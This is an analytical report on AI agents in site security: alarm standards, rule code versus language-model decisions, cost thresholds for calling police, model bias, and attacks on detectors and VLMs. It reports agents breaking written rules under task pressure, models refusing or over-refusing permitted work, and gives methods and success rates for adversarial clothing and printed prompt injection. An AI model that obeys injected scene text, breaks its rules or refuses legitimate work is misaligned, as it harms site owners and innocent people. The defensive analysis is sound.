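The draft describes an "agent" at the monitoring centre, evidently a person, who produces the score manually or with help from software. Level 2 can be based on video analytics that indicate a high probability of human presence, even if no operator saw the footage. Analytics can also be the evidence for Levels 3 and 4, for example by detecting a weapon held in a threatening way, and for deciding that no threat exists.

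The draft thus allows software to supply all the evidence for a score, but is unclear about whether software can assign the score without a person. The information for the police includes an operator number, which suggests that the drafters expected someone to handle the call. Existing products can use both a person and software. Bold Group's *Manitou TMA-AVS-01 Standard Enhanced Action Pattern Setup* (2023), a guide to monitoring software, describes a setup in which the answers to a set of review questions determine which level the software logs.

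The draft gives no number for a "very high probability", and a model's score is a poor guide to that probability when intruders are rare. If the company with 500 cameras never answered the phone, and the centre passed on every VLM-confirmed alarm as Level 2, nearly all of those calls would be false.

The draft's quality checks might not reveal this. At least every 90 days, a centre must review a random sample of 50 to 200 alarms and take corrective action if fewer than 80 percent have the right level. But the reviewers judge the level by the information available at the time, not by what the police found. A centre must also keep its records for 12 months, including the version of any analysis software. But it can keep a written description instead of the video, so nobody could check later whether the description was right.

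If the centre learns there is no emergency, it must try to cancel the police response, but cancelling doesn't always work. At Kenwood High School, officers detained students at gunpoint even though safety staff had cancelled the alert.

### Responses that already run without approval

The strongest evidence that these systems respond without human approval is for speaker warnings. Hakimo's dealership example comes from a real site, though the company is the only source for it. Hakimo and Ambient.ai also advertise that their software closes alarms automatically. This is plausible given the number of alarms, but it is a general product claim rather than a record of particular incidents. New York's police drones fly themselves, but that doesn't show that software decides when to send them.

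Most of the evidence for stronger responses is advertising. Lumana offers automatic lockdowns, and Wang describes a system that can send guards, police or emergency services without human intervention, but neither documents a case. For emergency calls, Lumana itself recommends combining the software with human verification, and ZeroEyes has people check every gun alert. To find out what a product does, a buyer can ask for the log of a real incident, with the time of each step and of the first human action. The buyer can then see whether the door locked before or after an operator pressed a button.

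## How the agent chooses a response

An agent can pick a response from the list, such as sounding a loudspeaker or locking a door, in one of two ways. In one design, a language model takes the site's response procedure and a description of the scene and chooses the action. In the other, the VLM only answers factual questions, such as whether a person is inside the fence, and fixed code turns the answers into an action. Sellers don't always make clear which design they use. Dell's *Agentic AI*, for example, describes software that makes "contextual decisions" and keeps people in the loop for sensitive cases, which fits either design.

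### The car lot under each design

Suppose the car lot's procedure reads: "If anyone enters after closing, play a warning. If they stay, send the guard. If they have a weapon or are stealing a car, get an operator to decide about the police." In the first design, this text goes into the language model's prompt with a list of permitted actions, and the model answers with one of them. In the second, an engineer translates the procedure once, into something like this:

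```
if weapon == "yes" or theft == "yes":
    alert_operator("possible police call")
elif person_inside == "yes" and lot_closed:
    if not warning_played:
        play_warning()
    elif seconds_since_warning > 60:
        send_guard()
elif person_inside == "unclear":
    alert_operator("check the clip")
else:
    log_only()
```

The VLM fills in `weapon`, `theft` and `person_inside`. Ordinary software fills in the rest from the clock and the log.

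The first design is more flexible. If the climber falls off the fence and lies still, this code plays him a warning and sends a guard a minute later, because nobody wrote a rule for injuries. A language model might well recognise that he needs an ambulance, although the procedure never mentions one. But it can also make exceptions nobody wanted, such as calling the police about a man who looks nervous.

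Code is more predictable, since the same facts always lead to the same action, and it is easier to audit. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes a system that checks a language model's plans for responding to computer break-ins. The system uses a rule engine as the checker because the engine gives repeatable results, records which rule a plan broke, and doesn't change when a supplier updates the model. A second language model in the same role would itself need auditing. At the car lot, an engineer could run last month's recorded facts through a revised rule and list every night when the action would have been different.

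But the translation into code can go wrong. In the example above, the engineer guessed that "if they stay" meant 60 seconds. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which used language models to turn policy documents into rules, warns that ambiguous wording can make the rules incomplete or incorrect, and that a compact rule language may not capture time limits. A site's procedure contains many such limits. Even well-tested code depends on its inputs. *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that a missing exception or an incomplete fact can still lead its own rules to a wrong decision.

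### Evidence from office work

The most direct comparison of the two designs comes from a logistics company, where *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automated the review of disputes over who was liable for damaged parcels. On 993 cases, its rules scored 79.6 percent as Python code and 69.8 percent as a prompt for Claude Opus 4.6. The prompted model did worse than approving every case, which would have scored 74.6 percent.

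That gap probably overstates the advantage of code. The code had 22 extra days of engineering, much of it on those same cases, and the researchers work for the company. On 1,462 cases held back from that work, the code scored 77.3 percent, while approving everything would have scored 76.6 percent. On a separate set of 139 cases, the code scored 74.1 percent and a model with only a minimal prompt scored 82.7 percent. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) reports similarly uneven results on policy and compliance decisions. Fixed rules raised overall accuracy from 53.8 to 61.2 percent, but the gain depended strongly on the task.

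Zha and colleagues also tried having a language model decide the cases that no rule resolved, instead of approving them automatically. Accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points because the model rejected too many valid claims. A security agent that does the same could treat too many harmless events as threats, and harmless events are far more common. Sending unresolved cases to an operator, as the code for the car lot does, is slower but safer.

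A prompted model also has trouble with long procedures. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) reports a test on customer-service procedures for banks, libraries and similar organisations. As the number of conditions in a procedure rose from 1 to 17, the prompted agent's success rate on permitted tasks fell from 87 to 18 percent because it refused more of them. The car lot's three sentences should not cause this problem, but a company with 500 cameras, several kinds of building and different rules for each shift could easily have 17 conditions.

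Whether a model follows a rule also depends on where it finds the rule. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as paying an invoice that still lacked a second signature. When the user stated the rule in the task, the models broke it in 4.7 percent of runs. When the rule was in an internal document instead, they broke it in 32.2 percent of runs, and in 43.6 percent if the software also prompted them to keep going until the job was done. They had rarely overlooked the rule. In 98 percent of the violations in this last condition, it had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent used any of the work tools.

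Under the same pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1 percent of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 90 percent. The test forces a conflict between the task and the rule that would not arise on most nights at a car lot. But an agent with the task "protect the site" and a procedure that forbids police calls without an operator's approval would face that conflict when a thief ignores the loudspeaker. In the sample that the researchers examined closely, the most common violation was using an emergency option outside its permitted conditions. A site that prefers the first design should therefore put the rules in the prompt and have code block any police call that lacks an operator's approval.

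Code doesn't have this problem, but it acts on whatever facts the VLM supplies. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, tested four systems that describe British police body-camera video as a list of events. The footage didn't support 13.6 percent of the events that the best system reported. That figure comes from only 27 recordings, all from moving cameras. Still, whenever the VLM wrongly reports a weapon, the code above will alert the operator to a possible police call.

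On balance, fixed code is the better choice for controlling locks, sending guards and calling the police, because a site's staff can check in advance what the code will do with each set of facts. A language model is more useful for describing the scene and alerting an operator to events the rules don't cover.

### When acting is worth the risk

Whichever design a site uses, someone has to decide how likely a threat must be to justify each response. Yao and colleagues point out that operators choose alarm thresholds without a principled criterion. Decision theory has a standard criterion, which weighs the harm of responding to a false alarm against the harm of missing a real threat.

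Let p be the probability that the threat is real. F is the cost of acting when there is no threat, and M is the loss that acting would avert if there is one. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and holding back has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p × (F + M) > F, so the agent should act when

p > F / (F + M)

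The costs in the table are illustrative. M is far smaller for the warning because many thieves would ignore it. In the last two rows, p is 0.3 percent, the precision of the alarms in the running example.

| | Speaker warning | Police call |
|---|---|---|
| F, cost of acting wrongly | $1 | $20,000 |
| M, loss that acting averts | $500 | $50,000 |
| Probability needed | 0.2% | 29% |
| Expected loss averted per alarm | $1.50 | $150 |
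| Expected cost of error per alarm | $1.00 | $19,940 |

The agent should therefore play the warning and not call the police. The warning is only narrowly justified, because if a needless one cost $2 instead of $1, the required probability would be 0.4 percent and the agent should stay silent. The result also depends on how well warnings work, since an M of $500 could represent a $5,000 theft that a warning prevents one time in ten.

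A warning also gives the agent more evidence. Suppose that a minute later the camera still shows a person inside the fence in half of the real intrusions but in only 1 percent of the false alarms. That leaves 3 of the month's 300 false alarms and 0.45 of its 0.9 real intrusions, so the probability of a threat is now 13 percent. This is too low to call the police but high enough to send a guard, which is worthwhile above 2 percent if a wasted trip costs $100 and a useful one saves $5,000. If the guard or an operator then watches the man break a car window, the probability is close to 100 percent and calling the police is easily justified. The agent therefore has a practical reason to start with the mildest response and add stronger ones as the evidence grows, although each step gives a thief another minute.

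### Costs that fall on other people

The required probability depends on whose losses are included in F, the cost of a needless police call. Most of the $20,000 represents the officers' time and, above all, the harm to a person they wrongly stop, search or injure. If the company counted only its own cost, say a $100 fine for a false alarm, the required probability would drop to 0.2 percent, and under the rule the agent would call the police on every one of its 300 false alarms a month.

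An average can also hide rare disasters. Most needless visits end with an apology, but a few are dangerous, like the one at Kenwood High School, where officers detained students at gunpoint. If one needless visit in 5,000 led to a death, and the site valued a life at $10 million, that risk alone would add $2,000 to F. No single site will ever have enough visits to measure that risk.

The costs depend on each other, although the formula assumes they are independent. A police department that receives 300 false calls from one company may stop coming, which reduces M for the real ones. The formula also treats every threat as equally serious. A teenager taking a short cut across the lot is a real trespasser, but a police call about him averts almost no loss.

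The hardest objection to the rule is that it adds up losses in dollars without considering who bears them. If the same few people keep being stopped because they work late or live near the fence, the total may look acceptable even though their treatment is not. A site can respond by setting limits that no saving may override, such as never letting the agent call the police without an operator. Choosing those limits is a moral decision that can't be derived from the formula.

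### Whether a model's confidence can serve as p

The rule needs a probability, and the easiest way to get one is to prompt the VLM for its confidence that an alarm is real. That works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 30 percent of the alarms it rates at 30 percent are real.

General-purpose models have done badly at this. *VMMU* (2025) tested models on Vietnamese exam questions with images and asked them to state their confidence after each answer. It then measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped by stated confidence. GPT-4.1 had an average confidence of 97 percent and a calibration error of 48 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 93 percent and 34 points. The reasoning model o3 was the most accurate of the three, but its average confidence was only 57 percent and its error was 18 points. Exam questions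 are very different from camera footage of a fence, but an agent that applied the cost rule to GPT-4.1's stated confidence would call the police about nearly everything it noticed.

Training can reduce a model's calibration error without making its confidence score more useful. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, studied small open models on mathematical problems with pictures. When they replaced the model's description of the picture with a different one, its confidence barely changed in about 40 percent of cases. In a version that other researchers had trained for better calibration, the share was over 80 percent. When the model's whole chain of reasoning was hidden from it, its confidence rose slightly. Its confidence also hardly changed in most cases after it wrote something like "wait, let me recheck".

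A model can still have a low calibration error despite this, because it can learn how often it is right on a type of question without examining the case in front of it. In the running example, a VLM that gave every alarm a confidence of 0.3 percent would be perfectly calibrated but useless, since it would never distinguish the thief from the tarpaulin. The probabilities behind a model's yes or no are a better starting point than a confidence that the model writes out. Song and Lee found these probabilities much better than the bare answers for ranking clips, but they also need to be checked against real outcomes.

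The company with 500 cameras has only about 11 real alarms a year, so it would again have to check a more common event, such as anybody being inside a fence after closing. Suppose that, in the company's records, somebody is inside 95 percent of the time when the VLM gives a probability of 95 percent, and one in 20 of the people found inside is a thief. The probability of a thief is then a little under 5 percent, which justifies issuing a warning and sending a guard but not calling the police. Because the one-in-20 figure comes from the records, the VLM doesn't have to estimate anyone's intentions.

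### GPT-4, Gemini and Claude on 928 doorbell videos

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) reports an experiment in which models did guess at such things. The experiment used 928 videos from the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas, which owners of Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras had posted publicly in 2019. Each video was under a minute long and showed one person. Paid annotators recorded what the person did, whether it was day or night, and the person's gender and skin tone. They labeled 39 percent of the videos as showing a theft or a break-in.

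The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video, along with a statement that the frames came from a home surveillance video of an unfamiliar person near someone's home. One prompt was "Is there a crime happening?" and the other was "Should the police be called?" Each model answered each question three times per video, for 2,784 answers per question. All three models are long out of date, so the results are not a guide to current products.

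None of Gemini's answers stated that a crime was taking place, and only 10 of GPT-4's and about 12 percent of Claude's did. Yet Gemini recommended calling the police 1,284 times, in about 45 percent of its answers. Claude did so at about the same rate, and GPT-4 did so in 20 percent of the answers it gave.

The next table compares the recommendations with what the annotators saw. The right-hand column follows from the answer counts that the researchers published.

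| Model | Said yes to police, no crime in the video | Said yes to police, crime in the video |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 38.5% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.0% | 46.6% |

Claude's recommendation came almost as often without a crime as with one, so it was nearly worthless as evidence. If these rates held for alarms of which 0.3 percent are real, a yes from GPT-4 would raise the probability that an alarm is real to about 1 percent, and a yes from Gemini would raise it to less than half a percent. Both are far below the 29 percent that the cost rule requires for a police call.

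GPT-4's figures also come from a small part of the sample. It refused to answer the police question 2,246 times, usually with a message that it couldn't help with the request, and gave usable answers on only 257 videos. An agent needs a way to handle refusals, because software that treated them as "no alarm" would have ignored most of the break-ins.

The models often disagreed about the same video, with "it depends" counted as a separate answer. GPT-4 and Gemini differed in 30 percent of cases, Gemini and Claude in 65 percent, and GPT-4 and Claude in 77 percent. Repeated answers from one model differed in less than 10 percent, so chance explains little of this. The models' standards differed, and some were strange. Gemini recommended calling the police for 65 percent of people who came to a door and left, but for 52 percent of thieves. Claude recommended it more often for people waiting at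 a door than for people breaking into cars. All three were more likely to recommend it at night, by 33 to 48 percentage points with other factors held constant. At the car lot, this would make a police call more likely for anyone there at night, including the salesman.

### Neighbourhood, skin tone and gender

Jain and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of the activity, the time of day, the person and the area. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the neighbourhood's share of white residents, GPT-4 was about 3 points less likely to recommend calling the police and Gemini about 1.6 points less likely. Claude's recommendations showed the same pattern, but the effect was small enough that it could be chance. The researchers had not told the models where the videos came from, and the footage usually showed only a few yards in front of a door.

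Gemini's explanations more often included phrases such as "casing the property" when videos came from neighbourhoods where white residents were a minority, while GPT-4's more often mentioned delivery workers when videos came from majority-white neighbourhoods.

The neighbourhood effect is less clear in the simple percentages than in the regression. For videos without a crime, all three models recommended the police about equally often in both kinds of neighbourhood. For videos with a crime, Gemini recommended the police 65 percent of the time in majority-white areas and 52 percent elsewhere. That would mean better protection for white residents rather than more false accusations elsewhere, which is also unfair but calls for a different remedy. These results are a good reason to test a product for a neighbourhood effect, but weak evidence of how large it would be, especially for GPT-4, which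 had only 257 videos.

Skin tone had no clear effect on GPT-4's or Claude's recommendations. Gemini was 6 points less likely to recommend calling the police for darker-skinned people, partly because it gave more ambiguous answers about them. GPT-4 was 9 points more likely to recommend calling the police for men than for women, and Gemini was 6 points more likely, but neither difference was statistically significant. Claude showed almost no difference between men and women.

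The researchers suspect that developers had already worked on skin-tone bias because everyone expected it. In MIT News' *Study: AI could lead to inconsistent outcomes in home surveillance*, Calacci said that a firm might test for skin-tone bias, but that bias by neighbourhood would probably go unnoticed.

The models in the experiment had no response procedure to follow and were asked only whether to call the police, which limits how far the results apply to security agents. A site that supplied written rules would probably get more consistent answers, though the results of Lee and colleagues give reason not to rely on that.

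### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on surveillance video with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study is a text-only test, *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026), in which Guey, Zhang and colleagues had 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, rate the urgency of invented 911 calls on a five-level scale. Each call had two versions that differed in one detail, such as whether the caller described the suspect as a Black man or mentioned Islamic dress. The prompt included an instruction to judge only the incident.

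The detail made almost no difference for violent events in progress, such as a stabbing. It moved the ranking of ambiguous calls, such as a man loitering or a bag left behind, by an average of 0.2 levels, and all 34 shifts of half a level or more came from these calls. The effect was largest for religious appearance and smallest for race.

Cues about a person's race or religion raised the urgency in some cases and lowered it in others. Islamic dress or a Muslim name led most models to rate an abandoned bag on the subway as more urgent, but led Claude to rank a man loitering near a monument more than one and a half levels lower. When a caller reported being followed home at night, describing the follower as a Black man lowered the average urgency. Developers may have overcorrected for some stereotypes and missed others. In all these cases, a person's appearance changed the response to an ambiguous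 situation, and security agents routinely face ambiguous situations, such as a man inside a fence at 2 a.m. with unknown intentions.

Refusals also persist in newer models. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) audited six VLMs and found that they refused questions about people's demographics at rates from 0 to 65 percent, depending on the group pictured. An agent built on such a model could fail to respond more often for some people than for others, although the audit's questions were not about crime. In August 2026, users of Google's AI search found that its advice on being alone with someone changed with the nationality they typed. It might suggest conversation with a Norwegian and calling the police about a Somali, according to *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Hajdari, 2026). These were informal trials of a search tool, and probably only the striking answers spread.

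Fixed code removes part of this problem, because it can't respond to a person's clothes or street unless someone adds a field for them. Bias can still enter through the facts the code receives. Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Fraser and Kiritchenko, which used AI-generated images and found that captions of Black men were more likely to mention weapons that weren't there. At the car lot, an invented weapon would set `weapon` to "yes", and the code would skip the warning and the guard and move to a possible police call.

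## Adversarial inputs and attacks on the agent

No one deliberately caused the errors described so far. An adversarial input is something a person puts in front of a camera or into a data stream to make a model err. An attacker may have any of four aims, and each requires different access.

| Aim | What it would mean at the car lot | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Go unseen | The detector doesn't mark the thief | A place in the camera's view, and a copy of the detector or a similar one to design clothing against |
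| Be judged harmless | The detector marks the thief, but the VLM answers "no intrusion" | Something the VLM can read in the camera's view, but no access to the software |
| Provoke a response against someone else | The agent sends a guard or the police to an innocent person | An object or pattern in the camera's view |
| Reach what the agent controls | The agent opens the gate or sends out footage | A stolen login or a way into the network, or scene text that the agent obeys |

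A thief in ordinary clothes can often avoid detection by using a gap in camera coverage. The gunman at Antioch High School was probably never in view of a camera running the software. Attacks on the models therefore matter most at sites that have already closed such gaps.

### How a printed pattern suppresses a detector

A thief goes undetected only if the detector's score for "person" stays below the threshold. Small changes to the image's pixels usually change that score slightly, so someone with a copy of the detector can calculate which small colour change at each spot on a shirt would lower it. They make all these changes at once, then repeat the process many times. A human observer still sees a man in a patterned shirt.

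A pattern tuned to a single picture would fail as soon as the wearer turned round. Researchers therefore simulate many views, which differ in distance, angle, light and background, and lower the average score over all of them. If T is the pattern, v is a view and s is the detector's score for the person, they look for the T that minimises

average over all v of s(T seen in view v)

The pattern can work even though the wearer's head, arms and legs remain visible, because the score depends on numbers that the detector computes from the whole area around the person. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on the observation that these numbers are usually larger at an adversarial patch than elsewhere. The pattern may therefore outweigh the evidence from the rest of the body.

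*VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing meant to fool detectors on drones, points out that a detector may still draw an accurate box around a person who gets a low score. The attack also succeeds if the detector gives that box the wrong class. A site could therefore treat any large object moving inside the fence after closing time as suspicious, whatever its class, but animals and tarpaulins would then cause more false alarms.

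Researchers usually design an adversarial pattern on the assumption that the attacker knows everything about one detector (a white-box attack), then test it on detectors that played no part in its design (a black-box test). *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) follows this approach. It displays its patches on a flat screen to make the tests repeatable, so it doesn't test the effect of folds in real clothing. The white-box assumption is realistic for a product built on an unmodified public detector, such as several in the YOLO family. If the supplier has trained its own model, the attacker has to hope that a pattern designed for another detector will also work on it.

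### From a 2019 patch to whole outfits

Zhang and colleagues credit Simen Thys and two co-authors with the first printable patch that hid people from a detector, in 2019. Most researchers who followed this approach tested their patches only from the front, because a patch has to face the camera. The 2019 patch is now mainly of historical interest. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested it in simulation against YOLOv5, a detector from 2020. It hid the person in 12.6 percent of images, compared with 12.8 percent for a random camouflage pattern.

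Small patches have a short range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports the strongest results at 1 to 1.5 metres with the wearer facing the camera, and calls the results at 30 degrees to either side "acceptable". People normally come this close to a camera at a door, but not to one at the fence of a car lot.

Patterns that cover a whole shirt and trousers work from farther away and from more directions. Wang and colleagues dressed a 3D model of a person in their adversarial clothing, AdvTiles, and placed it in street scenes they had altered to show sun, rain, dusk and night. The table shows how often the detector missed the person.

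| Distance | 2019 patch | Random camouflage | AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1% | 17% | 96% |
| 6 m | 14% | 30% | 93% |
| 7.5 m | 22% | 30% | 72% |
| 9 m | 28% | 32% | 61% |

Detectors miss more people at longer distances whatever they wear, so the random camouflage serves as a baseline. Compared with it, the adversarial pattern raised the miss rate by 79 percentage points at 3 metres but only 29 at 9 metres. The test did not go beyond 9 metres, so its results don't cover a camera 20 or 30 metres from the fence.

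The viewing angle made less difference. Success stayed above 95 percent from every horizontal direction, but fell from 99 percent when the camera looked down at 5 degrees to 89 percent at 30 degrees. Security cameras often look down more steeply than that. *AdvSerial* (2026) studies patterns against these high-mounted cameras and how weather, distance and posture affect them. So researchers no longer treat a high camera as a defence in itself.

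Clothing designed to fool detectors works less well in reality than in simulation. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested such clothing against detectors that use ordinary and thermal images. The clothes succeeded in 99.6 percent of simulated images. The researchers then filmed five volunteers indoors and outdoors, from all sides, from 2 to 15 metres away, between morning and nightfall. Across 5,220 pairs of images, the average success rate was 71 percent. The same detectors missed people in ordinary clothes in 9 to 20 percent of images.

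These are rates per image, and a thief appears in many images. If a detector misses him in 71 percent of frames and the misses are spread evenly, it still detects him about four times a second at 15 frames a second. A system that raises an alarm after a single detection would probably catch him. One that requires detections in several frames in a row, as many do to reduce false alarms, might miss him. The misses are unlikely to be spread evenly, since he may hold the same pose for seconds. *AdvSerial* links suppression of detections over many frames to tracker failures.

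How often such clothes hide a person also depends on the detection threshold. Zhu and colleagues counted a person as missed if no box around them scored above 0.6, and Zhang and colleagues used 0.5. A site with a lower threshold should miss fewer people in such clothes, but it will usually have more false alarms.

It is hard to say how any of this clothing would perform at night, when many security cameras switch to infrared light and record in black and white, which changes how printed colours look. Zhu and colleagues filmed with a phone and a thermal camera, neither of which is a good substitute for a security camera in night mode.

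### How much other models, cameras and sensors help

Some defences try to find and remove the pattern, and others train the detector to resist it. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences on Faster R-CNN, an older detector, with two people who turned in circles about 4 metres from a camera. One set of clothes evaded the undefended detector in 96 percent of images. Two defences made no difference, and the clothes still evaded the detector in at least 65 percent of images with each of the other seven.

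The most effective defence was adversarial training, in which the developer trains the detector on images altered to fool it. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector worked against the trained one only 5 percent of the time, but the success rate rose to 77 percent when the clothes were designed against the trained detector. The defence therefore works well until an attacker obtains a copy of the trained detector, and a supplier who quotes only the 5 percent figure would give buyers a false sense of security.

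Defences can also hurt detection when there is no attack. One of the nine defences, which blanks out areas that look like adversarial patches, cut the detector's average precision for people wearing harmless random patterns from 89 to 48 percent. A site that installed it to stop a rare attacker could miss many ordinary intruders in patterned jackets.

Running two different detectors forces an attacker to fool both, so it is a good defence against one who has prepared for only one of them. In Zhu and colleagues' simulations, clothes designed against any one of three other detectors fooled YOLOv11 in 1 percent of images or fewer. But clothes designed against all four detectors together fooled each of them in at least 96 percent of images, and fooled four more detectors that were not used in the design in 76 to 99 percent.

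A second camera at right angles to the first should catch some people in adversarial clothing whom the first one misses. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, most defences worked best when the person stood side-on, probably because the camera then saw less of the pattern. From the front, the clothes succeeded more than 80 percent of the time against every defence. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that newer patterns lose less of their effect from the side, though their figures for different angles come mostly from simulation.

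A thermal camera is a stronger addition because it measures heat instead of colour, but Zhu and colleagues designed their clothes to fool both kinds of camera. Detectors that merged the two kinds of image missed the wearers in 74 to 79 percent of the physical test images. Separate YOLOv11 detectors did somewhat better, missing them in 61 percent of ordinary images and 64 percent of thermal ones. If a site raised an alarm whenever either detector found someone, it would miss the wearer only when both failed, which from these figures would happen in at least 26 and at most 61 percent of images. Separate detectors therefore look better than merged ones, though the site would get false alarms from both.

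A vibration sensor on the fence is probably the best second sensor for this attack. It doesn't use images, so no printed pattern can affect it, and a climber has to touch the fence whatever he wears. None of the clothing studies tested cameras and fence sensors together.

### When a model treats a sign as an instruction

Visual prompt injection is possible because a VLM receives its owner's prompt and any text in the scene as tokens in one sequence. Developers can train the model to give the owner's prompt priority, but that is a learned tendency, and text on a wall can still influence the answer. A thief who exploits this doesn't have to hide. The detector still marks him correctly, but the text changes how the VLM interprets the scene.

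Most research on these attacks has used digital images. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, notes that few studies have explored text in real surroundings. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most detailed measurements in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*. They assumed an attacker who could place printed text in a scene and knew public facts such as the system's name, but could not see the owner's prompt or try the attack on the system first.

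The researchers first tested the attack on ten models, including versions of GPT-4, Gemini 1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2, in simulated streets and buildings. The models answered questions, planned tasks and chose directions. The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time against most models, but only 16 to 35 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers then put six of the models in control of a small ground vehicle in an office, on one floor of a building and on an outdoor road. In these tests, the attack succeeded 80 to 98 percent of the time.

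They also varied the conditions one at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six models.

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| 1 m from the text | 81–99% |
| 3 m | 50–89% |
| 5 m | 5–36% |
| Text seen straight on | 67–99% |
| Text seen at 45° | 53–82% |
| Text seen at 60° | 3–31% |
| Daylight | 61–100% |
| Night | 55–97% |

Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, but in their own results it mostly fails at 60 degrees. The attack depends on the model being able to read the text, so a camera high above a car lot is less vulnerable because it sees most text from far away and at a slant. The vehicle also drove towards the text, which a fixed camera can't do. But 5 metres isn't a safe distance in general, because a zoom lens can make distant text readable.

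A second set of experiments found that attacks succeeded much less often. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models had to edit pictures or plan a household robot's movements, and the pictures contained text that conflicted with the user's explicit instruction. In the comparison of all seven models without any defence, the misleading text changed the plan in 0 to 11.5 percent of cases.

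Part of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted successes. Ling and colleagues recorded one if a chosen word appeared anywhere in the answer, while Chang and colleagues required the whole plan to move closer to the attacker's goal than to the user's. Chang and colleagues also started with plain text, whereas Ling and colleagues used text they had selected for its effect. When Chang and colleagues strengthened the wording, the average success rate against GPT-4o's picture editing rose from 8 to 29 percent, and to 51 percent when the text tried to replace the task with another.

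Together, the two experiments show that the weakness exists in models from several companies and survives printing, daylight and darkness. Neither is close to a security agent's work, because no model had to decide whether a person was breaking in. Ling and colleagues' models also date from 2024. The results don't give a success rate that a site could apply to its own cameras.

### Why an agent can't ignore every sign

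One defence is to make the VLM ignore all text in the scene. Ling and colleagues tried this by telling the models to disregard text, and by running software that finds text and covers it before the image reaches the model. Covering all the text worked best, but it also removed signs that a vehicle needs to find its way. Covering only certain keywords let more attacks succeed, because harmful text doesn't have to contain a suspicious word.

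Chang and colleagues call this problem trust boundary confusion. In ordinary software, a trust boundary separates the owner's commands, which the program should obey, from outside data, which it should only process. A sign in a scene can fall on either side, because an agent should act on some signs and not others. In one of their demonstrations, a user asked a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o to put a toy in a box. A handwritten note warned that the toy's paint was still wet, but the unprotected agent ignored it. In another test, words in a nearby artwork made the agent raise a false safety alert and refuse a legitimate request.

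A model that ignores text is therefore safer from attackers but can make other mistakes. In the comparison of seven models, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text, but it also followed only 4 percent of the helpful text, such as a notice that a picture was under copyright. GPT-4o followed 8 percent of the misleading text and 65 percent of the helpful text. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a filter that removed every embedded instruction, both figures fell to zero.

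A security agent needs text for similar reasons. The name on a van can explain why two men are unloading boxes at night, and a hazard sign on a shed may mean that a guard should not go in alone. Someone in trouble may hold up a written request for help. But the VLM doesn't need text to decide whether a person is climbing the fence. A site that asks separate questions could cover the text for the fence question and leave it visible for questions about vehicles or hazards. Covering text reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the software that finds text can miss it when the contrast is low.

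Chang and colleagues propose a more flexible defence that splits the work into three calls to a model. The first only lists the text and symbols in the image. The second compares them with the user's instruction and classifies them as a legitimate constraint or a distraction. The third makes the plan, following the text if it is a constraint and ignoring it if it is a distraction.

Under this design, misleading text succeeded against the GPT-4o agent less than 6 percent of the time for each of the seven kinds of wording the researchers tried. The agent still followed 81 to 100 percent of the helpful text. Six of the seven models did about equally well in a wider test, but DeepSeek-VL followed only 38 percent of the helpful text. The design needs three model calls instead of one, so a clip that took half a second to check might take a second and a half.

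The under-6-percent figure probably overstates how well the defence works, because the researchers reused text they had written for unprotected agents. The clothing experiments showed that an attack can be much more effective when its designer knows the defence. The first step also copies text from the image into the input of the next model, which may again treat it as an instruction. Chang and colleagues found that this remained a problem for one kind of wording.

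### Invisible changes to the video

An attacker who can alter the image data can manipulate the agent without using a sign. Chang and colleagues used a full copy of the Qwen2.5-VL model to calculate faint noise, which they then added to images. The noise made the agent follow the attacker's plan 85 to 94 percent of the time. The three-step design reduced this only to between 34 and 56 percent, because the noise also affects the models that do the checking.

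Saving the image again as a compressed JPEG, which discards fine detail, was much simpler and worked better, cutting the attack's success rate to between 3 and 8 percent. Compression also removed the effect of helpful instructions that the researchers had hidden in noise, which they consider a drawback. This hardly matters for a security camera, because real warning signs aren't hidden in noise.

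The noise also rarely worked on other models, succeeding in at most 14 percent of cases on InternVL and about 1 percent on GPT-4o. A thief would need a copy of the site's model and a way into its video stream, and somebody with that much access could replace the live video with a recording of an empty lot. Encrypting the video and checking that it comes from the right camera would help against both attacks.

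### False alarms on purpose

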